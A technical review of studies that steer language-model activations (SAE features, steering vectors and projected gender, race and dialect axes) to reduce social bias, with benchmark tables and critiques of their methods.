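The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists all 29 features. Four respond to text about gender roles, sexism or gender bias, three to discrimination or insults, and six to neutrality or balance. Others respond to ageism, disability, political ideologies, agreement or refusal. Only three concern ethnicity or culture, and one of them is about Asian food. None has a description such as "the person is a woman".

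Most of these features therefore don't represent demographic attributes such as gender or race. Marks and colleagues' gender features activated on words about women, whereas the "gender bias awareness" feature activates on discussions of gender bias. Those discussions contain many stereotypes because they describe and criticise them, so turning the feature up won't necessarily make the model less biased.

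In one example, Durmus and colleagues prompted the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave six completions, five with female pronouns and one with a male pronoun. With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and a note that women have historically dominated nursing but that many nurses are men. At 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed getting more men into elementary teaching. One sample per setting can't establish a trend, but the steered responses discussed gender bias more, as the feature's label suggests, without giving a less stereotyped answer.

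### The range from −5 to 5

Steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on MMLU and PubMedQA scores, but accuracy fell sharply at more extreme values. The researchers were surprised to find roughly the same range for all 29 features. They call this range the "sweet spot" and report their bias results only within it.

A steady knowledge score doesn't rule out other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines steering a model while it learns a new task. Steering against hallucination, the tendency to make things up, left MMLU scores essentially unchanged on three models. But it also made the models refuse far more harmful requests, and the success rate of attacks on them fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. The extra refusals may be welcome in this case, but they couldn't have been predicted from the MMLU scores.

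Steering within the sweet spot considerably changed Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on bias and politics. The table shows the main results of raising the steering factor from −5 to 5, or from 0 to 5 for "multiple perspectives".

| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias on BBQ | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias on BBQ | +13% |
| Multiple perspectives | Age bias on BBQ | −17% |
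| Multiple perspectives | Disability bias on BBQ | −7% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |

The political changes are in percentage points. For example, the left-wing feature lowered the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost zero. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the BBQ changes are also in percentage points or relative to the starting score.

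The "gender bias awareness" feature had a larger effect on age bias than on gender bias, although it doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated. The immigration feature is also narrower than its name implies. It responds to the idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers, which might have little to do with a question about asylum or border security.

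Two features, "multiple perspectives" and "neutrality and impartiality", reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, which could happen if the model answered "unknown" to questions with a clear answer. "Multiple perspectives" is more promising because it left accuracy about the same, although it lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%. Neither feature represents a group, so steering them probably changes how willing the model is to take a side rather than what it associates with women or older people.

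The study has no control with randomly chosen features. An and colleagues ran such a control on CLIP embeddings and found that random features reduced gender skew as much as gender features did. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the 13% rise in age bias came from a link between gender and age, and how much any change of that size to the activations would have caused.

### Features that read the input and features that drive the output

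Anthropic concludes that the contexts in which a feature activates don't reliably predict what steering it will do. The equations for an SAE help to explain this. A feature's strength depends on its encoder direction e, while steering adds its decoder direction d. If c is the size of the edit and g is the slope of an answer's score with respect to the activation, then for small edits

change in the answer's score ≈ c × (g · d)

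The encoder direction doesn't appear in this formula. The slope g depends on the model's later layers, which don't affect the SAE's training loss. In the worked example with gender and skill axes, moving an applicant along the skill axis doesn't activate the gender feature, but steering with that feature changes the skill score.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles in Google's Gemma 2 models. They start with the 20 words (or pieces of words) that a feature's decoder direction most promotes when they apply the model's final layer to it directly. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are among these words. For the output score, they turn the feature up while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and calculate

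P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

for whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest. The output score is the increase in P. If steering makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, and the word was very unlikely before, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough, the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. It makes the model more likely to output "hair", and when it was turned up to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

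In a random sample of 100 features per layer, high input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both measures, and few features scored high on both. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the number of related words per steered passage from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

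Arad and colleagues then used their filter on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards a given concept, and report a two- to threefold improvement over scores other researchers had published. When they ran the unfiltered SAE themselves, it scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. The strictest filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for competing methods include all concepts.

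Choosing features by a statistical score has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with only the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal, and suggests adding related features that the SAE has split from the same concept.

An output score would help discard features that do nothing useful when steered. Anthropic couldn't have used it to foresee the rise in age bias, because it measures only whether a feature makes the model more likely to write the words associated with that feature. A feature that reliably makes a model write "sexism" would score well whether the model's answers became more or less sexist.

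### Twelve fairness features in a vision-language model

Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, also chose features by their descriptions, but steered PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about pictures. They selected 12 features, with descriptions such as "the concept of fairness" or "references to gender equality and disparities", from SAEs that Google had trained on Gemma 2, the text model inside PaliGemma 2. They tried five ways of adding each feature, with coefficients from −40 to 40.

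The VisoGender test has about 700 photographs of people at work, and the model must choose the caption with the right pronoun. Some photographs show one person, and others show a worker with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient. In a misleading version of the test, the question gives the wrong gender. The bias measure is accuracy on women minus accuracy on men, averaged over occupations, so a negative value means the model does better on men. The table shows the best edit for each test, on versions of the model that take 224-pixel and 448-pixel images.

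| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224, one person | 58.2% | 69.2% | −0.75 | −0.60 | −40 |
| 224, two people | 61.7% | 64.9% | −0.14 | −0.01 | −40 |
| 224, one person, misleading | 52.4% | 67.8% | −0.85 | +0.36 | +40 |
| 224, two people, misleading | 50.1% | 55.3% | −0.90 | +0.53 | +40 |
| 448, one person | 54.6% | 70.9% | −0.89 | −0.03 | +40 |
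| 448, two people | 57.1% | 65.8% | −0.57 | +0.11 | −40 |
| 448, one person, misleading | 50.7% | 62.1% | −0.83 | −0.35 | +40 |
| 448, two people, misleading | 49.0% | 53.5% | −0.92 | −0.10 | +40 |

Steering worked best for the large-image model on pictures of one person. Assuming the test had equal numbers of men and women, the unedited model was right about 99% of the time for men and 10% for women, because it chose the male caption almost every time. Steering largely corrected this, bringing accuracy to about 73% for men and 69% for women.

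The other rows make it doubtful that the feature represents fairness. On the misleading questions, the small-image model went from a strong bias towards men to a substantial bias towards women. The same feature, described as "terms related to gender dynamics and equity", produced the best result in seven of the eight rows, but the coefficient was +40 in four of them and −40 in the other three. If the feature represented fairness, turning it down should not also make the model fairer.

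Sasse and colleagues tried many combinations of feature, method and coefficient, and chose the best ones using the same pictures on which they report the results, so they would see some improvement by chance. A fairer test would fix one edit in advance and try it on new pictures.

### Steering vectors from 300 examples for each type of bias

Another method computes a direction from labelled examples of biased and unbiased answers. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, did this for eight of BBQ's categories in Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023. For each category they used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same BBQ question, but one ends with the letter of a less stereotyped answer. They subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's and took the first principal component of the 300 differences.

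These directions distinguish kinds of answer, not groups of people, so they aren't demographic axes either. But unlike Anthropic's features, they come from the behaviour the researchers wanted to change. Siddique and colleagues added each direction at layer 13 or 14 and tuned its strength on a further 300 questions per category. They then compared steering with a written instruction to be fair, fine-tuning on the same examples, and Self-Debias, in which the model checks its own candidate answers for bias. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

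| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Fairness instruction | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering had the highest BBQ accuracy in seven of the eight categories. The exception was religion, where it reached 58.0%, against 65.7% for the instruction and 67.3% for fine-tuning. The directions also transferred to CLEAR-Bias, which uses manipulative prompts to try to provoke stereotyped answers. On StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and other sentences, the average gain was only about one point, and the score for religion fell from 87.6 to 83.5.

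Siddique and colleagues report BBQ accuracy but not its bias score, and they don't separate the ambiguous questions from the clear ones. In one of their examples, steering changes an answer from a named person to "can't answer", so the average could hide a drop in accuracy on clear questions. They also don't report how steering along each direction affected the other seven categories, and they leave such interactions to future work.

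### Whether reducing one bias worsens others

Anthropic's result on age bias raises the possibility that an edit aimed at one group harms another. Evidence from several methods suggests this happens often, though not always.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods, all using labelled directions, on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how much of the possible improvement an edit achieved on its target:

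effectiveness = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

An edit that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% has an effectiveness of 20%. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on all other tests, computed as the square root of the average squared change. If two other scores move by +3 and −4 points, entanglement is √((9 + 16) ÷ 2), or about 3.5 points.

Edits against bias never reached 20% effectiveness, possibly because the models already did well on those tests. Despite these small gains, the edits changed how often two of the models made things up. When Siu and colleagues limited the edits to relevant prompts, reducing bias on BBQ could make Qwen 2.5 7B worse on ToxiGen, which tests whether the model agrees with toxic statements about a group. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% whatever the target, while flattery and other social behaviour changed much more. Testing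 only reasoning and knowledge would have missed most of these side effects.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested how mitigating bias in one category affects the others. They applied four mitigation methods to ten models, each time targeting gender, race, religion or profession, and measured all four categories with StereoSet. The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores in the other categories became significantly worse in 31.5% of the comparisons.

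StereoSet's combined score complicates these results. If L is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, then

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers L to 85 and leaves S unchanged, the score falls to 68, even though the model's answers are no more stereotyped. Some of the 31.5% may therefore reflect general damage to the model. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but it has only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves S by more than a point.

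Two of the four methods projected out a direction based on contrasts such as "He is" and "She is", similar to the edits in earlier sections. Projecting it out at one layer reduced stereotyping in the targeted category in only 35% of runs, and projecting it out at five layers did so in only 42.5%.

Fine-tuning can also have such effects. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on BBQ's gender questions and tested them on all its categories. Overall accuracy rose in every category. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three models, and one model also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. The models must have named a person more often when they should have answered "unknown". Paraschou and colleagues don't report whether those answers followed stereotypes, so it is unclear whether the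 models gained a new bias or just made a new kind of error.

Spillover can also be beneficial. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a method that targeted only gender and race but also improved scores for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The models were BERT and its relatives, which are much smaller and older than current chatbots. On a measure where 50 is ideal, BERT's overall score fell from 60.48 to 51.86. TinyBERT's fell from 58.16 to 46.22, and a score below 50 indicates a preference for anti-stereotyped sentences.

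### Prompting as an alternative

Prompting is a simpler alternative to steering. To test it, Durmus and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet written opinions on abortion or immigration, then asked it the political questions on both topics. The table gives the percentage of answers that opposed abortion or immigration.

| Opinion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
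| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1 | 40.9 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings on abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.5 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1 | 48.5 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.7 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.9 | 51.9 |
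| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Changing the prompt from "generally for abortion rights" to "generally against abortion" moved answers about abortion by 70 points and answers about immigration by 35, or 50% as much. Steering with the anti-abortion feature moved them by 50 and 21.6 points, or 43% as much. By this measure, prompting was about as specific as steering and had a larger effect. The immigration answers may have shifted because the model inferred the person's other political views from their opposition to abortion, which could be reasonable. The feature might have worked in a similar way.

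Stronger wording didn't always have a stronger effect. The strongly anti-abortion prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one. Durmus and colleagues tried prompts only on the political questions, so it is unknown whether an instruction to consider several points of view would have reduced bias on BBQ as much as the "multiple perspectives" feature did.

Prompting is well ahead on AxBench for steering towards concepts in general. It scored about 1.07 at both layers, roughly twice the best filtered result of Arad and colleagues. The ranking is still in dispute, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. In Chand and colleagues' experiments, a prompt reduced the targeted stereotypes in 45% of runs, slightly more often than either form of projection. A method that edits the model's weights reduced them in 72.5% of runs, though its results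 varied most.

Steering did better than prompting in two studies, but both comparisons have limits. Sasse and colleagues tried five fairness prompts on PaliGemma 2, and even the best left accuracy unchanged on all eight tests. However, they used versions of the model without instruction training, which may be poor at following such requests. In Siddique and colleagues' study, the fairness instruction achieved about 70% of steering's gain on BBQ, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points, compared with 4 for steering. This loss came from adding the instruction to exam questions that mostly had nothing to do with bias, so it matters less if the instruction can be limited to relevant requests.

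## A gender axis taken from a chat model's own predictions

Siddique and colleagues needed 300 labelled pairs of prompts for each type of bias. Cyberey and colleagues avoid labelling by using the model's own predictions to sort the prompts. They ask the model which gender a sentence suggests, then build the axis from the probabilities of its answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans published the study under a new title, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, in November 2025.

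### Sorting prompts by the model's answers

The sentences come from an existing collection, which ChatGPT wrote using lists of stereotypically masculine and feminine words. Each prompt asks for the gender in one sentence and supplies the start of the answer, such as "The gender mentioned is". The disparity score is the probability that the next word is female minus the probability that it is male:

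s = P(female words) − P(male words)

If the female words get a total probability of 0.70 and the male words 0.10, the score is 0.60. Prompts that score above 0.05 count as female-leaning, those below −0.05 as male-leaning, and the rest as neutral.

The method uses the word lists instead of the gender labels that come with the sentences. Each list has 11 entries, plus variants with capitals or a leading space. The female list includes "she", "feminine" and the symbol ♀. The method also depends on the choice of sentences, which ChatGPT wrote to be gendered.

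Neither list has a word for a nonbinary person. The method gives a score of zero, meaning neutral, whether the model assigns all its probability to "nonbinary", splits it evenly between "male" and "female", or detects no gender in the sentence.

### The weighted difference

At each layer, Cyberey and colleagues average the activations of the neutral prompts and use this average, h̄₀, as the origin. The female side of the axis is a weighted average, in which prompts with higher scores count for more:

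v_F = Σ s(h − h̄₀) ÷ Σ s

The sums run over the female-leaning prompts. The same formula applied to the male-leaning prompts gives v_M. The axis is the difference between the two after scaling each to length one:

v = v_F/‖v_F‖ − v_M/‖v_M‖

To see what the weights do, suppose the horizontal coordinate represents gender and the vertical one the topic of the sentence. Measured from the neutral average, one female-leaning prompt with a score of 0.9 is at (10, 0), and another with a score of 0.1 is at (2, 8). Their plain average, (6, 4), points 34° away from the gender direction, while the weighted average, (9.2, 0.8), points 5° away. Weighting helps when weakly gendered prompts carry more unrelated information, as in this example.

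The neutral prompts affect the axis only because of the scaling. Without it, h̄₀ would cancel out, since the formula subtracts it from both sides.

This gives one candidate axis per layer. To choose between them, Cyberey and colleagues check on separate prompts whether each input's position on the axis has the same sign as its score. The error is

error = √[(1/N) Σ s²]

where N is the number of prompts and the sum includes only those with mismatched signs. A mismatch on a prompt that scores 0.9 therefore adds 81 times as much to the sum as one on a prompt that scores 0.1. They take the layer with the lowest error, excluding the last 5% of layers, so they don't have to test the edit at every layer.

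### Moving each input by its own distance

Let u be the chosen axis scaled to length one. The edit is

h′ = h − (h·u)u + λu

With λ = 0, this is ordinary projection. A positive λ places every input at the same point on the female side, and a negative λ places it on the male side. The edit applies to every token at only one layer.

Suppose three inputs have positions 6, 1 and −4. Subtracting 4 from each would correct most of the first input's lean, but push the second well onto the male side and make the third even more male. Projection moves each input by the size of its own lean (−6, −1 and +4), so all three end at zero and none is over-corrected.

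The edit works only if an input's position on the gender axis reflects its bias. When Cyberey and colleagues used the ordinary difference in means on Qwen-7B, some male-leaning prompts fell on the female side, and the edit corrected them by the wrong amount.

The edit also measures positions from zero rather than from the neutral average that helped define the axis. Choosing the layer by matching signs favours layers where zero happens to separate female-leaning from male-leaning prompts, but it may not do so in another task.

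### Results on eight chat models

The bias score in this study is the root mean square of the disparity scores, so a model that always gave the two word lists equal probability would score zero. The table shows this score before and after projection with either the difference in means or the weighted difference. The last column gives the correlation between positions on the weighted axis and disparity scores.

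| Model | Before | After, difference in means | After, weighted difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
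| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The weighted difference left less bias than the difference in means on six models, the same amount on Qwen-1.8B, and slightly more on Ministral-8B. Its results also depended little on the threshold for neutral prompts. Each model's remaining bias varied by less than 0.05 across eight thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. Both methods used prompts that the model had sorted, so the comparison doesn't show whether human labels would have produced a better axis.

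The edit almost eliminated the bias in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only halved it in Llama-3.1-8B, a difference that is harder to explain. Cyberey and colleagues report that bias falls more in models where positions on the axis correlate more strongly with the scores, but that correlation is 0.98 in both of these models. Across all eight models, the strength of that correlation has a correlation of about 0.5 with the fall in bias, which drops to about 0.2 without Mistral-Nemo-12B.

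They also suggest that the edit works less well when the model's scores are less clearly divided. In most of the models, the scores cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the middle cluster is wide in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. But Llama-2-13B and Qwen-7B have wider middle clusters than Llama-3.1-8B, and the edit left much less bias in both. Granite-3.1-8B has the narrowest middle cluster, yet it still had a bias score of 0.24 after the edit. Another possibility is that some models also store gender along other directions. Positions on one axis could then track the answers almost perfectly, even though the model could still give the same answers without that axis.

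The bias score also counts correct answers as bias. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicit gender words with neutral ones in only half of the sentences. In the other half, if a sentence contains "she" and the prompt asks which gender it mentions, "female" is the right answer. A score of 0.02 means that Mistral-Nemo-12B gave male and female words almost equal probability even for these sentences, so the edit removed the ability to identify a stated gender as well as a stereotype. Separate results for the explicit and neutral sentences would show how much of the improvement was desirable. The study also has no test of general knowledge or reasoning after the edit.

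### Transfer to pronoun sentences

Winogenerated is a set of sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a surgeon assures a patient that ___ "would do the best possible job". The model chooses between a male, a female and a neutral pronoun. For a similar sentence about a dietitian, the unedited Qwen-1.8B gave "she" a probability of 0.5, "they" 0.3 and "he" 0.2.

In an earlier version of the study, Cyberey and colleagues applied the existing gender axis to these sentences in Qwen-1.8B. The sentences' positions on the axis still correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female over male pronouns. But most positions were above zero, including those of many male-biased sentences, and the edit under-corrected the male-biased sentences.

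A correlation can't reveal this problem because it doesn't change when every position shifts by the same amount. Suppose the axis points in the right direction, but a neutral sentence in the new task has position 2 instead of 0. Projection still moves every sentence to 0. A male-biased sentence at −1 should move by +3 but moves by only +1. Another at 1 should move by +1 but moves by −1, which makes it more male. A female-biased sentence at 6 should move by −4 but moves by −6.

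Making the edit 50% stronger did not help. Cyberey and colleagues then averaged the activations of a third of the Winogenerated examples and measured positions from that average. With this correction and the stronger edit, more sentences ended up close to neutral. At twice the normal strength, the biases reversed, as they should when every input moves to the opposite side of a correctly placed origin.

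Applying such an axis to an unseen task would therefore require at least a sample of inputs from that task. The sample needs no gender labels, but its average must be neutral. If 80% of the sentences describe people the model classifies as female, the average will be on the female side and the edit will move everyone towards that side. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit avoids this problem by giving the two group averages equal weight, but it requires labels. The strength of the edit may also need adjusting. A general chatbot receives many kinds of request and may need a different origin for each.

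The later version of the study uses the revised edit with λ and doesn't mention re-centring. It reports average pronoun probabilities over about 1,200 sentences. With λ near zero, neutral pronouns were the most likely in Qwen-1.8B, and male and female pronouns had similar, lower probabilities. Moving λ in either direction made the expected pronoun more likely and neutral ones less likely. This shows that the axis controls pronouns outside the prompts it was built on. But it doesn't show that the edit corrected individual sentences, because the male and female averages would also be similar if half of the sentences strongly favoured "he" and the other half strongly favoured "she".

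### Names and job titles

In the job-title test, Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what a named person works as at a hospital, in the technology sector, or in one of seven other industries, and counted the job titles in its answers. They used 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 gender-neutral first names. Although the prompts contained no explicit gender words, feminine names fell on the female side of the axis and masculine names on the male side, with neutral names generally closest to zero.

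Before projection, the largest differences between feminine and masculine names were for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Projection substantially narrowed the gaps for most common titles. It also made the model more likely to give masculine names a neutral title such as "healthcare professional".

The study charts the titles with the largest gaps but gives no overall measure of bias, so the size of these results is hard to compare with those above. In the earlier version of the study, this test also used re-centred activations. Vaguer answers can narrow a gap without making the model's associations with men and women more similar. If the model stopped saying "nurse" for Evelyn and "doctor" for Daniel and called both "healthcare professionals", the gap would narrow, but the old associations could return as soon as someone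 asked for details.

### Gender as a single dimension

The method assumes that one axis captures both explicit gender, such as "she", and implicit gender, such as a trait that the model associates with women. Some sample texts from Qwen-1.8B suggest that an edit can change implicit gender without changing explicit gender. When Cyberey and colleagues asked for a description of a woman named Tiffany, the unedited model described a slender woman with long hair who was devoted to her family. With λ = 0, the model described Tiffany as a muscular professional athlete with broad shoulders, but still called her a woman and used "she".

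Larger values of λ changed both. At −20, Tiffany was "a tall, athletic man" and a devoted husband, although the prompt had asked for a woman. At +30, a man named Robert became a woman who worked in fashion marketing and wore pencil skirts and high heels. At −50, he ran a construction company. These are single samples from a small model, but they show that moving along the axis can change a character's occupation and clothes as well as gender.

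A single axis leaves out nonbinary people and may also be unstable. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* that the vector for a concept varies with the data and training used to find it, which makes it less robust in practice. The misplaced origin on Winogenerated is a related problem, although the direction itself transferred reasonably well there.

Separate axes for gender and race can also miss bias against people in a particular combination of groups. Suppose a model approves 70% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 70% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, white people and Black people, so testing for gender or race alone would show no bias. If the model represents these combinations along a third direction, removing the gender and race axes could leave the bias intact. *Assessing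 the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) describes such combinations as a conceptual and technical challenge for methods designed around single axes. Cyberey and colleagues list the same problem among their work's limitations.

### A race axis built from dialect

The final version also includes experiments on race, and according to its abstract, the method generalises to racial bias. Each prompt in these experiments quotes a sentence and asks for the speaker's most likely race based on the dialect. Half of the sentences are in African American English. Some of these are tweets, which people had paired with standard English versions, and others are machine translations of ordinary chatbot instructions. The disparity score is the probability of words such as "Black" and "African" minus that of "White" and "Caucasian".

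Cyberey and colleagues built the axis from 1,000 prompts in each variety and tested it on about 1,200 others. Some models guessed one race much more often than the other, so the team gave more weight to prompts with less common scores when sampling. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, projection made the average probabilities of the two races similar, and changing λ shifted them in the expected direction. The paper reports the results only in charts.

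The test shows that the edit can stop a model from guessing race from dialect. Because it uses the same kind of prompt as the search for the axis, it leaves open whether the model would treat Black and white people more equally in other tasks. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) later built race axes from similar dialect data and applied them to decision tasks.

The axis also mixes race with dialect, though many Black Americans don't speak this dialect and some people who do aren't Black. Steering along it can also change details other than race and dialect. In one sample, raising λ to 25 turned Robert, whom the prompt had specified as white, into an African American man from the inner city of New York who played basketball. The prompt contained nothing about his home or hobbies.

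Removing a race signal may increase bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares base models with aligned ones, which are trained further to be safer and more helpful. When the words "black" and "white" could refer to either race or colour, the aligned models were 52.2% less likely to interpret them as race. The paper hypothesises that a model's safeguards against racial bias activate only when it represents race, so a model that fails to represent race gives more biased answers. The paper therefore steers models towards awareness of race. Whether projection is safe may depend on whether the model uses the race signal to discriminate, to avoid discriminating, or both.

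### Steering towards African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also steers along a dialect axis, but explicitly avoids treating dialect as a proxy for race. It addresses chat models' tendency to continue African American English text in standard English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The paper uses "SAE" to mean Standard American English and doesn't use sparse autoencoders.

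The axis is a labelled direction. The researchers took 7,000 tweets in African American English, had Google's Gemini translate them into standard English, and averaged the differences between the activations of each pair. To choose the layers, they added noise to the words that mark the dialect, restored the original activation at one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the user's dialect. They then steered the four layers with the largest effect, in proportion to that effect:

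h′ = h + βwu

Here u is the dialect direction at a layer, w is that layer's share of the total effect, and β is the overall strength, tuned on 1,000 other pairs. The method adds the same amount to every input, whatever dialect the user writes in. Cyberey and colleagues wanted inputs from both groups to look alike, but here the model is meant to follow the user's dialect, so damage to standard English is an obvious risk.

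The table gives results on 2,000 unused pairs. The match rate is how often the model chooses the continuation in African American English after a text in that dialect. Log-probability bias measures how much more likely the standard continuation is under the model, summed over both kinds of context. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so a rise for standard English indicates damage.

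| Model | Match rate before | Match rate after | Bias before | Bias after | Standard English perplexity before | Standard English perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 60.6 | 48.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 70.8 | 60.3 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 50.1% | 57.3 | 49.7 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 66.2% | 68.9 | 60.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
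| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 89.3 | 82.9 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 34.9 | 27.6 | 15.5 | 15.7 |

Steering raised the match rate by 18 to 24 points, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning on text that kept to the user's dialect. Prompting was also weaker. But the match rate is sensitive to where the researchers cut each tweet into a context and a continuation. Moving the cut raised the unedited Phi-4's rate from 40.1% to 60.1%, about as much as steering did. The researchers explain that the mismatched continuation comes from the translated sentence, so a bad cut can make it repeat or omit words, and the model then avoids it for reasons unrelated to dialect.

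The paper's main measure, log-probability bias, barely depends on the cut. It fell by 7% to 21%, a much smaller improvement. Reducing it to zero may not be realistic, because a model can give an unusual spelling a low probability whatever the context.

Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% in five of the six models and by 19.4% in Phi-3. After a text in standard English, all six models chose the standard continuation about as often as before, with a drop of at most 3 points. Scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test rose or fell by at most 2.5 points.

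Three native speakers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the unsteered ones. The speakers belonged to the research team, and none came from the South.

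Steering along the axis also made sentiment classification somewhat more consistent across dialects, though the researchers had not built the axis for that task. They asked each model to label two dialect versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Steering raised the share of pairs with matching labels by 4 to 14 percentage points, for example from 74% to 86% in Phi-4. Even in the best models, 14% of pairs still got different labels. All the tweets came from one collection, so it is unclear whether the axis would work as well on formal writing or transcribed speech.

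## Race in clinical notes

A hospital note can reveal a patient's race without stating it, for example through a diagnosis, a mention of an interpreter, or a nurse's choice of words. Ahsan and Wallace looked for race features in models that read such notes, then tested them in simple and realistic tasks. Removing the features substantially changed the patients a model invented, but barely affected its decisions about realistic cases.

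### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using SAEs with about 16,000 features each. The discharge summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and described adults who identified as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, but in both models the classifier trained to predict race gave its largest weight to a feature for the term "African-American".

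This single feature predicts race moderately well. In pairs of notes, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, its peak strength is higher in the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

Explicit mentions of race may explain more of this than the 4.3% suggests. If a share p of Black patients' notes state their race, and the feature is silent in every other note, the expected result is

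p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used records from the same database, and only about 10% of its Black and white patients were Black. In a sample with that proportion, 4.3% of all notes could include up to 43% of Black patients' notes, enough to produce a result of about 72%. Ahsan and Wallace don't report how the mentions were divided between the two groups.

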